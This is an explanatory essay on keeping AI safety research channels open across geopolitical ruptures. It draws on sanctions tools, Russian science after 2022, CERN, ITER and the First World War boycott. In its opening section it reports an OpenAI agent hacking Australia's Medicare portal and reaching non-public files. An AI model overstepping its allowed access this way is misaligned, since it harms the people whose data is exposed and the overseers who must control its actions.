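# Keeping AI safety research channels open across geopolitical ruptures

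## Research channels and how ruptures close them

A research channel is any regular route by which researchers in different countries exchange findings, data, methods or warnings. Examples include journals, yearly conferences, shared laboratories and telephone lines between ministries. A rupture is a break in relations between states through war, sanctions or open hostility. During a rupture, states tend to cut research channels along with trade and travel. This can threaten channels that make a dangerous technology safer for both sides. For example, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear arms limits while their governments prepared for war with each other. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem, chiefly between the United States and China.

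### Why one country's failure is another's problem

AI safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misuse as deliberately using a system to do harm, and malfunction as a system's failure to work as its developer or user intended. In the report, loss of control means that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

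*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides AI safety research into estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, building systems that behave as specified, monitoring and correcting them once they are running, and preparing society for the failures that still occur.

Harm of this sort crosses borders easily. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can then download and alter them. As *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall or contain such a model after release. The Singapore group puts the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. If a laboratory in one country releases a capable model with weak safeguards, criminals everywhere can download it the same day.

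AI agents, which plan and act online with little supervision, offer a more direct route. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an agent from the American company OpenAI hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, which Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’...*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays inside the Australian government. Australia and the United States are close allies. If the portal had belonged to a rival of the United States, that rival's government would have had good reason to suspect an attack and fewer people to call about it.

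The basic reason rivals might cooperate is that neither can manage the risk alone. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add other reasons from the history of strategic technology. A country that is ahead may give a safety method away because its own people are safer if the rival uses it. Rivals may also want to share costs that neither wants to pay alone, or to know enough about each other to avoid an accidental war. The Singapore group compares AI to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information. This comparison makes cooperation on AI look a little easier than it is, because countries may worry that a rival's better AI will decide a war, and Boeing and Airbus have no such worry about each other's planes.

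### The forms a channel can take

Scientific contact between rivals has taken many forms, and most of the examples here come from Bucknall and colleagues.

- Open publication and conferences: Chinese and American researchers write AI safety papers together, and since 2017 Americans in the field have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country.
- Shared facilities: the United States and Russia are partners in the International Space Station.
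- Standards committees: through the International Organization for Standardization, countries have agreed on common standards for cryptography while each kept its own secure systems.
- Unofficial dialogues: the International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Western and Chinese scientists together and issue joint statements.
- Joint technical projects: in the Joint Verification Experiment, Americans and Soviets worked on verification, meaning methods by which one party checks that another is keeping to an agreement.
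- Transfer of safety methods: in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon.
- Government talks: American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a dialogue on AI.
- Incident channels: these are agreed lines by which one government quickly warns another of a serious accident or event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials as an early step, and Washington and Beijing took up the idea of an AI incident channel in 2026.

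Research channels differ in what they can carry. A published paper conveys only what could be written down. Much of what a good engineer knows is tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down. It passes between people through repeated contact, so they need to share a laboratory or a project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex technologies required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. Early permissive action links were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapon. If AI safety methods turn out to be more like the complex technologies, the channels that would help most are also the ones a suspicious government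 will close first.

### Track one, track 1.5 and track two

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track one talks are between governments, as at the Geneva meeting of 2024. Track two talks, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, involve only private experts. Track 1.5 talks bring together private experts and officials, with the officials attending in an unofficial capacity, as USIP's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* explains. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, gives the example of a track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear strategy that two think tanks ran between 2004 and 2019. Serving American and Chinese officials and officers met retired officials and scholars there.

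In practice, the tracks overlap. A professor may arrive with something close to instructions from their government, and an official may speak more freely over dinner than they are officially allowed to.

NTI values the unofficial tracks because they are available when official ties are dormant or strained. They can also lead to official agreements, as track-two talks did with the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. But a Princeton University study of American support for track two judged it less useful where the parties to a conflict do not think negotiation is in their interest, and gave Syria as one such case. Private meetings can keep an idea under discussion until governments want to pursue it, but they can't create that interest.

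### The tools that close channels

Governments usually restrict scientific contact indirectly, through rules about money, goods and people that make the contact illegal, expensive or frightening.

The bluntest American tool is the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps. Under the rules in OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*, the government blocks the assets of listed people and organisations, and Americans generally may not deal with them. For a listed university, that rules out most of what a collaboration needs, from contracts to shared equipment.

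The Commerce Department's Entity List is narrower and is not a ban, though people often take it for one. It names foreign organisations, including research institutions, to which exports of specified goods and technology need a licence. An organisation can be listed for acting against American security or foreign policy interests, even if it has broken no export rule. *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security last updated in November 2025, confirms that American companies may deal with listed organisations, but warns that transactions "of any nature" carry a "Red Flag" and advises caution. This leaves room for some research collaboration. An employee of Huawei, which the department listed in 2019, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

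Export controls also cover talk. BIS's *Deemed exports* page defines a "deemed export" as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Permanent residents and naturalised citizens are exempt. According to guidance from the University of Pittsburgh, a laboratory demonstration or a spoken briefing can count as an export even if no object leaves the room. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* notes that most university research deals in information that the controls exclude. But somebody has to establish that for each project, and projects close to industrial or military practice are the most likely to fail the check.

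A funding ban keeps contact legal but removes the money for it. Partial bans are common. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) observe that Europe's attempts to fund research jointly with China have had limited success, and that access to projects close to the market remains restricted.

Visas and payments are less dramatic obstacles, but quite effective ones. A refused visa keeps one person from a conference, while a bank that declines to process fees can keep out a whole university. The Entity List does not itself forbid bank transfers to listed bodies. But knowingly financing a shipment that breaks the export rules is an offence, and a bank earns so little from a conference fee that it has little reason to take a risk. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, records an 89%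 fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, with an 80% drop in the last year alone. Visa policy is only one possible cause of the decline.

Governments can also target scientists at home. Between 2018 and 2022, the United States tried to curb foreign interference and intellectual property theft through the China Initiative, a heavily criticised programme that investigated Chinese researchers working in the country. Such investigations affect more than the people they name, since a colleague who reads about one may drop a joint project that was legal.

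Institutions do the same on a larger scale. Bucknall and colleagues describe how academics who work with rivals may face checks of the partner's name against sanctions lists, the partner's possible military links, and the research subject against the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. A university that gets this wrong risks civil or criminal penalties, but it suffers no visible financial loss if it turns away a harmless partner. Its lawyers will therefore tend to permit much less than the law allows, and official advice that treats every dealing as a red flag makes them more cautious still. This excess caution is hard to measure because there is no record of collaborations that never started.

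### Contact and its critics

The argument for keeping channels open starts from shared risk. If an accident or a badly guarded model in one country can hurt people in another, both gain when the less careful side learns better methods, and each needs a way to warn the other. Governments described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" in the declaration they signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

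Critics of contact have several serious replies. The most technical one is about capability spillover, which occurs when safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and that also made models perform better. A country in the lead has more to lose from spillover than one that is behind. Joint work can also expose secrets, for instance when researchers who study AI-assisted cyberattacks need to know where a power grid is weak. A dishonest partner could also plant a hidden flaw in shared software.

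Some historical evidence supports the critics. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and Bucknall and colleagues count it among the Western ventures that significantly boosted Chinese technology. But in 2015 the same laboratory produced deep residual networks, a design that advanced AI everywhere, including in the West. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how much one values the West's technological position relative to China's.

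Two further objections are political. Ordinary scientific relations with a state that has just invaded its neighbour make that state look respectable, even if the topic is harmless. A government can also use talks to delay, discussing safety at length while its laboratories carry on as before. Better technical safeguards address neither objection. Respectability has been the bigger issue with Russia, while spillover matters most where the other side has the laboratories to exploit what it learns.

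### What Russia can and cannot show about China

The two countries are far apart on that last point. Stanford HAI counted 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. An earlier version of the count, which had 50 and 30, also lists five models from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Russia is missing from that chart, which covers only selected places. Stanford HAI also reports that China leads the world in AI publications and citations, and that the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7% in March 2026.

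Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, describes Russian systems such as GigaChat as niche products for the home market, above all for the state. Almost all the major Russian models build on foreign ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Kiselev accepts that war, sanctions and emigration widened the gap, but sees its root cause in weak property rights and the lack of independent courts, which an American historian of Russian science had pointed out in 2016. The Indian think tank Gateway House largely attributes the gap to isolation. Kiselev's explanation seems better, and it means that Russia's place in AI is poor evidence of what a rupture does to a country's AI research.

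Russia can still misuse AI without leading in it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how Russia adapts AI models for government and military use, with a target of 130,000 large drones a year. But a safety researcher looking for a counterpart who works on the most capable systems is much more likely to find one in Beijing or Shanghai than in Moscow. The contributors to the Singapore Consensus include people from Alibaba, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, but nobody from a Russian institution.

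Russia is the better case for studying ruptures themselves. Its break with the West dates to February 2022, and the losses that followed can be compared with the years before. Western governments simultaneously used many of the tools that close research channels, on a scientific community with long-standing Western ties.

Research ties between the United States and China have instead weakened slowly. Researchers in the two countries still write more papers together than those in any other pair, as Bucknall and colleagues note, but Gallo and colleagues find the two moving apart since the 2000s. They took about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and compared the number of joint papers between each pair of countries with the number expected from each country's total collaborations and partners. This accounts for the fact that some countries collaborate far more than others overall. In 2021,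 for example, Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France and Tunisia wrote 52, but papers with France made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers and only 5% of Italy's. On this measure, the American-Chinese tie is weaker than expected for two countries of their size, and the shortfall has grown even as the number of joint papers has risen.

Lessons from Russia therefore apply only partly to China. The same American offices keep the lists of restricted parties, and the same banks and university lawyers read them, so the Russian case can show how a conference or journal behaves when a partner is listed. But cutting off Russian AI laboratories deprives the rest of the world of little knowledge about the most advanced systems, whereas a similar break with China would separate the researchers who build and test most of those systems from one another.

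## Russian science after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The first Western institutions cut ties with Russian science the next day, before any sanctions law required them to. Western governments followed over the next few months, while the Russian government made it more dangerous for its own scientists to have contact with foreigners.

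### Who cut what, and when

On 25 February the Alliance of Science Organisations, which represents Germany's main research bodies, recommended immediately freezing work with Russian state institutions. The German government suspended its scientific cooperation with Russia and asked other European countries to do the same. DESY, a publicly funded particle accelerator centre in Hamburg, stopped visits, conferences and joint papers with Russian institutes.

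On the same day, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended its partnership with Skoltech, a graduate university on the edge of Moscow that it had helped to set up in 2011. In August 2022 the US government put Skoltech on the SDN list, which made the break much harder to undo because MIT could no longer reverse it on its own.

In March 2022 the European Commission stopped paying Russian organisations in its research programmes, including Horizon Europe, and signed no new contracts with them. A month later it removed Russian public bodies from projects already under way. France's national research centre, the CNRS, suspended only new forms of collaboration. In June the White House told American agencies to wind down government-to-government research with Russia. *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) counts nineteen packages of EU sanctions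 by the end of 2025, some of which restrict research partnerships.

Nearly all of these restrictions applied to institutions. Most governments left individual scientists free to write papers with Russian colleagues, and most journals still considered Russian manuscripts. According to Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023), the *Journal of Molecular Structure* seems to be the only journal that openly banned authors from Russian institutions, although one cancer researcher said that some journals in his field banned them quietly.

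In practice, broader sanctions restricted individuals too. Direct flights between Russia and the EU or the United States ended, so Russian scientists had to change planes in a country such as Turkey or Serbia, at two or three times the old fare. Russian bank cards stopped working in Europe, and visas became hard to get. The effect was worst at institutions on sanctions lists. Alexander Nozik, a physicist at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, told Science|Business that US sanctions had blocked all of the institute's research collaboration and its purchases of American-linked hardware and software. He also lost access to a private account on the code-sharing site GitHub.

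### Pressure from Moscow

The risk of prosecution at home also gave Russian scientists a reason to avoid foreigners. By 2023, three specialists in hypersonic flight faced treason charges. One of them, the 76-year-old physicist Anatoly Maslov, went on trial in a closed court that June and later received a 14-year sentence. Colleagues protested in a public letter that he had only presented work at international conferences and joined international projects. Another physicist, Dmitry Kolker, died in Federal Security Service custody in 2022 after officers took him from a cancer clinic.

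Both men were accused of passing secrets to China, a country friendly to Moscow, so replacing Western partners with Chinese ones was not enough to keep a Russian scientist safe. Official permission also gave little protection. According to Andrey Kalinichev, a Russian-born physicist in France, some of the accused had clearance from the security services at the time.

Scientists in fields with no military use were also afraid. Andrei Gudkov, an American cancer researcher who left the Soviet Union in 1990, told Science|Business that some former colleagues would no longer take phone calls from the United States. The Russian government warned scientists against working with "unfriendly countries" and announced that it would stop counting conference participation when assessing researchers.

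It isn't clear how much each of these pressures mattered. Kalinichev puts fear of prosecution first. An anonymous scientist still in Russia thought it unimportant compared with visas and the cost of travel. Both may be right about the people they know, because a hypersonics expert and a botanist face very different risks of prosecution when they attend the same conference.

### Why some shared projects survived

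Several large joint projects with Russia fared very differently after the 2022 invasion, so comparing them can help show what protects a collaboration.

| Project | Legal tie | What the partners relied on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russian institutes | Five-year agreement that renewed itself unless one side gave notice | Russian staff, money and equipment | Ended in November 2024 |
| CERN and the Dubna institute | Agreement with the same renewal rule | Staff and equipment for existing experiments | Runs to January 2030, with no new projects |
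| ITER | Treaty between governments | Russian magnets, superconductors and heating equipment | Continues, with new agreements in 2026 |
| International Space Station | Treaty between governments | Russian engines and American electricity | Continues |
| ExoMars rover | Agreement between space agencies | A Russian rocket and landing platform | Stopped in March 2022 |
| eROSITA telescope | Agreement between space agencies | A German telescope on a Russian spacecraft | Stopped in February 2022 |

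CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took the longest to decide. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked there before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). The CERN Council, which represents the member states, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 but kept the cooperation agreement in force. Such agreements renew automatically every five years unless one party gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The Council decided to give notice in 2023, and ties with Russian institutes ended on 30 November 2024.

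CERN's break with Russian institutions was expensive but manageable. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in contributions to running costs, plus equipment worth 50 million francs. They spent more than two years transferring the Russian teams' tasks and know-how to others. The Council cut ties with institutions rather than with Russian nationals, so Russian physicists could stay if they had an employer elsewhere, and about 90 people found one. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

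CERN nevertheless kept one partner in Russia. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow, opened in 1956 as the socialist countries' counterpart to CERN. Its members today include Armenia, Egypt, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. In CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the Council recognised JINR as an intergovernmental organisation but noted that Russia pays for most of it. JINR's agreement with CERN had the same five-year renewal rule as Russia's.

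In June 2024, the CERN Council's vote to exclude JINR fell short of the required two-thirds majority. Many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed exclusion, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. Because the agreement renewed automatically unless someone gave notice, governments could help preserve it by abstaining, without having to defend it.

A CERN spokesperson called the remaining relationship with JINR symbolic, which slightly understates it. Hryn'ova found 244 JINR researchers and family members with access to CERN's sites in November 2025, and another 80 researchers with access to its computers. But CERN starts no new projects with JINR and admits only scientists who were already involved, so without young researchers the channel will eventually close even if nobody ends it.

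ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, kept Russia as a member after the invasion. The EU covers about half the cost, and six other members, including Russia, contribute 9.1% each, largely by making parts, Science|Business reported. *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (Science|Business) reports that EU sanctions explicitly exempt the project. However, a 200-tonne Russian magnet due to leave in May 2022 sailed from Saint Petersburg only in November because the EU had closed its ports to Russian ships (Euronews, 2022).

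Russia's part in ITER has since grown. The reactor's new design needs more microwave heating, and ITER expects Russia to supply 20 more of the devices that provide it by 2032, with an option for another four. In June 2026, ITER's director-general signed an agreement on joint research and the training of young scientists with Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, parts of which are under sanctions (ITER, 2026). Russia's science minister visited the ITER site the following month and called it "a unique space of trust" (ITER, 2026).

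Among joint space projects, too, some continued and others stopped. Cooperation continued on the space station, where Russian engines provide much of the thrust that maintains the orbit and American solar panels supply part of the Russian section's power. In July 2022 the two countries' space agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members. ExoMars, a European rover meant to look for signs of past life on Mars, was months from launch on a Russian rocket when the European Space Agency suspended the partnership in March 2022. The launch is now due in 2028. The German team behind eROSITA, an X-ray telescope, switched it off two days after the invasion, about halfway through a planned series of eight surveys of the whole sky.

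The most visible projects did not suffer most, although politicians might have been expected to find them hardest to defend. The space station, the most famous of the six, survived, while eROSITA, which few people outside astronomy had heard of, did not. A low profile may have helped JINR, as Hryn'ova argues, but visibility explains little about the other outcomes.

Physical dependence on Russia better explains which projects survived, but it seems to protect a project only where stopping would immediately do damage that nobody could later repair. ExoMars depended on Russia more heavily than CERN did, yet Europe gave up the joint mission within weeks. Its rover could wait in a clean room for six years, whereas the International Space Station would gradually fall, with people on board, without its Russian engines. ITER is in between, since other members could probably have made Russia's parts,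 but only after long delays to a project that was already late.

Treaties help preserve scientific ties mainly through their rules for leaving. When members of the European Parliament asked in 2025 about ending ITER's reliance on Russia, the EU's energy commissioner replied that a member can leave only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. Russian seismic stations that monitor for nuclear tests under another treaty also kept working. By contrast, a single German team could turn off the eROSITA telescope. Ties tend to last longer when more parties must agree to break them, especially if they continue by default without an agreement.

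European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), a Ukrainian critique of Europe's nuclear ties with Russia, rejects legal difficulty as an excuse for keeping them. It cites CERN as proof that governments can leave even very large scientific projects if they want to, though it concedes that ITER has a different legal structure. The argument still has merit, because ITER's exemption from sanctions is also a political choice. The EU wrote the exemption and could remove it, and Russian parts would then stop arriving whatever the treaty says about membership. Six cases are too few to separate these explanations properly, and the projects that survived tended to have both a treaty and hardware that was hard to replace.

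### What the publication counts show

Russia's research output fell most steeply in conference papers. According to Science|Business, the number of conference papers with at least one author based in Russia fell from about 35,000 in 2021 to about 20,000 in 2022. The count for 2023 was 10,597 by mid-November. In a conference series from Britain's Institute of Physics, where Russians had published more papers since 2000 than anywhere else, the number fell from nearly 6,000 to 1,023 and then to 106 over the same period.

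The loss of real contact was probably smaller than those numbers suggest. Before the war, Russian universities had used conference proceedings to raise their publication totals, and a government programme that began in 2021 removed the incentive by counting only journal articles. Some of the missing papers would have involved little conversation with other researchers. Still, Kalinichev reported seeing one or two Russians, or none, at meetings that a dozen or two would once have attended.

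The evidence from journal articles is more disputed. In September 2024 *Times Higher Education* published *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*, in which four researchers based in China, Norway, Russia and the Netherlands argued that in general it was not (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024). They used the Web of Science, a large database of journals, to track Russian publications month by month from January 2022. Russian researchers published 6,265 papers in that month and 3,282 in January 2024, but the share with a foreign co-author, which had varied between 37% and 47% during 2022, stayed at around 40%.

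They accepted that the number of joint papers had roughly halved. The disagreement is over whether to look at that number or at joint papers as a share of all Russian papers. Suppose the share had been exactly 40% in both months. Then about 2,500 of the 6,265 papers in the earlier month would have had a foreign co-author, compared with about 1,300 of the 3,282 in the later month. The number of joint papers would have fallen by almost half, but their share would have stayed the same because Russia's papers without foreign co-authors fell just as fast.

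The studies also measure collaboration differently, which widens the gap between their findings. According to the data company Clarivate, the proportion of Russian papers with an American co-author fell from 10.1% to 6.7%, and the proportion with a German co-author fell from 10% to 5.4%. Zhang and colleagues instead used relative intensity, which adjusts for how much each country collaborates overall, as does the measure Gallo and colleagues applied to AI papers. This adjustment matters because the American share of Russia's collaborations can shrink as China's share grows worldwide, even if Russia and the United States have not drawn apart. On this measure, Russia's tie with the United States was stable and its tie with Germany was only slightly weaker.

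The share of Russian papers with foreign co-authors is the right measure of whether foreigners have abandoned the Russian scientists who still publish, and they mostly have not. For research channels, the number of joint papers matters more, since half as many papers means fewer people in contact, even if the share is unchanged. The share also leaves out everyone who has stopped publishing, and it could still be high if only a small, well-connected group remained.

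Particle physics was the one clear exception to the stable picture. The field relies on shared machines and agreements between states, and its collaboration with Russia fell sharply. Before 2022, Russia had always ranked between fifth and seventh among the countries that publish most with CERN, but in 2023 it ranked sixteenth.

Zhang and colleagues blame the general decline mainly on Russian policy, including budget cuts, repression and the emigration of leading researchers. In *The academic cost of international conflict*, Sánchez Bachiller (2025) tried to separate such causes within one field, economics. The study matched 1,266 economists based in Russia with 2,487 elsewhere who had been publishing for equally long and had similar recent output and citations. It then compared how the two groups changed after the invasion. The group in Russia published 9.4% fewer journal articles than would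 be expected from the matched group.

Sánchez Bachiller argues that these economists were as productive as before but met a barrier at international journals, because their output of working papers, books and other unreviewed work did not fall significantly. That inference is weak because the estimate for unreviewed work is also a drop of nearly 10%, but it is much less precise, and the data fit anything from a 25% fall to a 10% rise. Total output fell by 14%, which looks much like lower productivity. The evidence against a boycott by foreign readers is stronger. Citations of papers that Russia-based economists had published before the war fell by about 6%, but the drop came overwhelmingly from other authors in Russia, and citations from abroad hardly changed.

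Economists need no laboratory and often work in small groups, so the 9.4% loss among economists may well be smaller than the loss in experimental fields. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) covers every field, using the addresses on 1.5 million publications from Russian institutions between 2000 and 2023 to track researchers. More than 5,500 researchers left Russia in 2023 alone, and the number publishing from inside the country fell by over 60,000 between 2021 and 2023. The second figure includes both researchers who emigrated and those who stayed but published nothing in 2023.

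Ding's statistical model shows a sharp jump in departures in 2022, but it has only two years of data after the invasion, and departures were already rising from about 2020. The data on collaborators are more informative. Among researchers who stayed in Russia, western and northern Europe's share of collaborations fell from 41% in 2013 to 35% in 2021 and 30% in 2023. East and south-east Asia's share more than doubled over the decade, to 13%. The war appears to have accelerated an existing shift. Ding excluded papers with more than 100 authors, including many from CERN, so these figures barely reflect the loss in particle physics.

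China became Russia's largest research partner in 2023, ahead of Germany and the United States. Science|Business counted 3,538 joint Russian-Chinese articles in 2022 and 3,280 in 2023, with a few hundred more expected once the year's data were complete. China moved up mainly because collaboration with Western partners declined and Russia's total shrank. Neither China nor India, which stayed neutral in the war, made up for the lost Western collaboration.

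All these studies also have a timing problem, because a joint paper can take years to appear and many of those from 2023 report work that began before the invasion. The fall was largest in conference papers, which appear faster. By early 2025, Science|Business described Russian science as increasingly isolated, with joint papers involving Europe and the United States still falling.

### The case for a boycott, and the reply

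Many Ukrainian scientists think that the West did not go far enough in cutting scientific ties with Russia. They asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing with researchers at Russian institutions and to leave the room when those researchers speak at conferences. Olga Polotska, who directs the National Research Foundation of Ukraine, told Science|Business that even collaboration between individuals is unacceptable, because Russian researchers belong to institutions that are part of the system waging the war. The Russian Union of Rectors gave this argument some force in March 2022, when it published a statement supporting the invasion signed by the heads of well over a hundred universities.

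The Ukrainian argument is most detailed about JINR. Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works for the CNRS and on one of CERN's main experiments, went through the institute's yearly research plans and checked its partners against a sanctions database. At least 80 of its 212 Russian partners were under sanctions. Ukraine had sanctioned most of them, the United States 35 and the EU 20. Raduga, a design bureau across the river from JINR, has cruise missiles that include the Kh-101, the type that hit a children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024. JINR's plan for 2016 lists Raduga as a participant in its computing project. In 2014, JINR reported testing electronic modules both at CERN and at Raduga, where a military representative supervised.

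JINR also works with institutes in occupied Donetsk and Crimea, which Hryn'ova thinks helps make the occupation look normal. Ukraine imposed sanctions on JINR itself in August 2025. Hryn'ova also argues that exempting any one institute can give the others a way around the ban. When the United States restricted scientific contact in 2014, JINR moved much of its work to European laboratories, and after 2022 it often stood in for Russian institutes that could no longer take part.

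A shared computing project and a test bench show how knowledge from CERN might reach a missile designer, but they don't show that it did. Still, a government deciding whether to keep a channel open will rarely have proof of a leak, and a leak would be easy at Dubna.

Russian scientists who opposed the war objected to a full boycott. Thousands of them had signed an open letter against the war within days of the invasion, before a new law made such statements punishable. The rectors did not speak for them, and a full boycott would have punished both groups. Gudkov called the refusal of Russian manuscripts discrimination that "only works in favour of Putin", because it supports Putin's claim that the outside world hates Russia. An anonymous scientist in Russia told Science|Business that most academic research there is too remote from practical use to help the army.

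That last claim is believable for cancer biology or pure mathematics, but much less so for the institutes around Dubna. The two sides may therefore disagree less about individual fields than they seem to. They mainly disagree about whether a scientist paid by a Russian institution can be separated from it. CERN kept scientists who found another employer. This was humane to those who could leave, but it didn't help someone who had to stay in Novosibirsk with elderly parents.

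Western physicists also disagreed about whether CERN should keep its ties with JINR. Hannes Jung, a retired DESY physicist, told Physics Today that keeping them preserved a channel of communication for later. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, thought CERN should cut them. Sher still believed in science as diplomacy and expected relations to resume after the fighting, but pointed out that Ukraine, unlike the Cold War, was "a hot war".

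### Artificial intelligence

Russia's ties with the West in AI were mostly commercial and academic. Samsung opened an AI research centre in Moscow in 2018. Yandex, the Russian search company, had a Dutch parent, a Nasdaq listing and researchers who published at the main international conferences. Skoltech taught and researched machine learning with MIT's help. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology was also a centre for machine learning.

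The war broke up much of this within three years. The United States sanctioned the two institutes. Nvidia, whose processors train most large AI models, stopped sales to Russia in March 2022 and closed its office there that autumn. Yandex's parent sold the Russian business in 2024 and continued operating from Amsterdam as Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. Even ordinary programming ties suffered when the Linux project removed several Russian maintainers that year.

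Researchers also left Russia. The exiled newspaper *Novaya Gazeta Europe* counted more than 270 academics who had gone abroad by August 2023, with more from computer science than from any other field. The full number is certainly far higher, and Russia's digital minister put the loss of IT specialists in 2022 alone at about 100,000. Moscow had tried to keep such workers by exempting them from conscription, with limited success. The rupture therefore moved a good part of Russia's AI expertise abroad instead of cutting it off. A Russian machine learning researcher now in Berlin or Belgrade can work quite freely with Western colleagues, while former colleagues in Moscow have fewer people to talk to.

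Some foreign links remain. Chinese companies such as Huawei have expanded their research in Russia, according to Nozik. Researchers at institutions not under sanctions can still publish abroad and write papers with foreigners. But AI researchers present much of their best work at conferences, and Russians have withdrawn from conferences more than from any other part of scientific life. The steady share of joint journal articles may therefore overstate how connected Russian AI research still is.

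In AI safety, by contrast, there was little cooperation with Russia to lose. The field was small everywhere in early 2022, and Russia had no known counterpart to the Western laboratories and institutes that specialise in it. When governments began to discuss the most capable systems at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain invited China despite objections at home, and Russia took no part. The main unofficial dialogues since then have been between Western and Chinese experts. There appears to be no publicly known, regular AI safety dialogue between Western and Russian researchers, although Russian diplomats still attend UN talks on related subjects such as autonomous weapons.

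AI research also lacks the protections that saved the space station and ITER. No treaty governs it, no partner holds a component that the others need, and a single university or company can quickly end a collaboration, as MIT did with Skoltech. A Russian engineer who found a dangerous flaw in a widely used model could still publish it or email someone abroad, if they were willing to take the risk at home, but they would have to work out for themselves whom to contact.

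## What cutting scientific ties has cost, and what it was meant to achieve

Russia's publication counts show how far contact fell after 2022, but not how much the loss harmed research. A scientist who loses foreign colleagues may find others, or may work just as well alone. Measuring the harm requires comparing scientists who lost their ties with similar scientists who kept them. Economists have made such comparisons for the First World War and for the American campaign against Chinese influence in research, and ecologists have estimated how losing Russian stations affects data on the Arctic.

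### Allied and German science after 1914

The First World War split the scientific world into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium. Allied scientists answered with a boycott. In the last months of the war they began planning the International Research Council, which kept scientists from the Central countries out of international associations and most international meetings. The boycott formally ended only in June 1926.

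*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses library stamps and conference records to trace the break in scientific ties during and after World War I. A German chemistry journal that took 26 days to reach Harvard before the war took about 500 days in 1917, and still took 100 in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. Every international conference in 1919 excluded Germans, and about half still did in 1925.

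To find out what this did to research, the economists compared fields that had depended heavily on enemy science with fields that had depended on it much less. For each field in each country, they measured how much of the leading research that scientists cited before the war came from home, from friendly countries and from the enemy camp. They defined leading research as work that ended up among the most cited in its field, or in the top 1% in the strictest version. American biochemists relied heavily on Germany, and 32% of their citations to leading research went to the enemy camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. The war disrupted both groups in similar ways, for example because their students were drafted, so if the biochemists' output fell further, the loss of German research is the most likely reason.

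Scientific output did fall further in fields that had relied more on research from enemy countries. The study followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930, and its estimates imply that American biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year in top journals after 1914, relative to American biologists. For Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on enemy science, the implied loss was 55% relative to a field that had cited leading research only from its own country.

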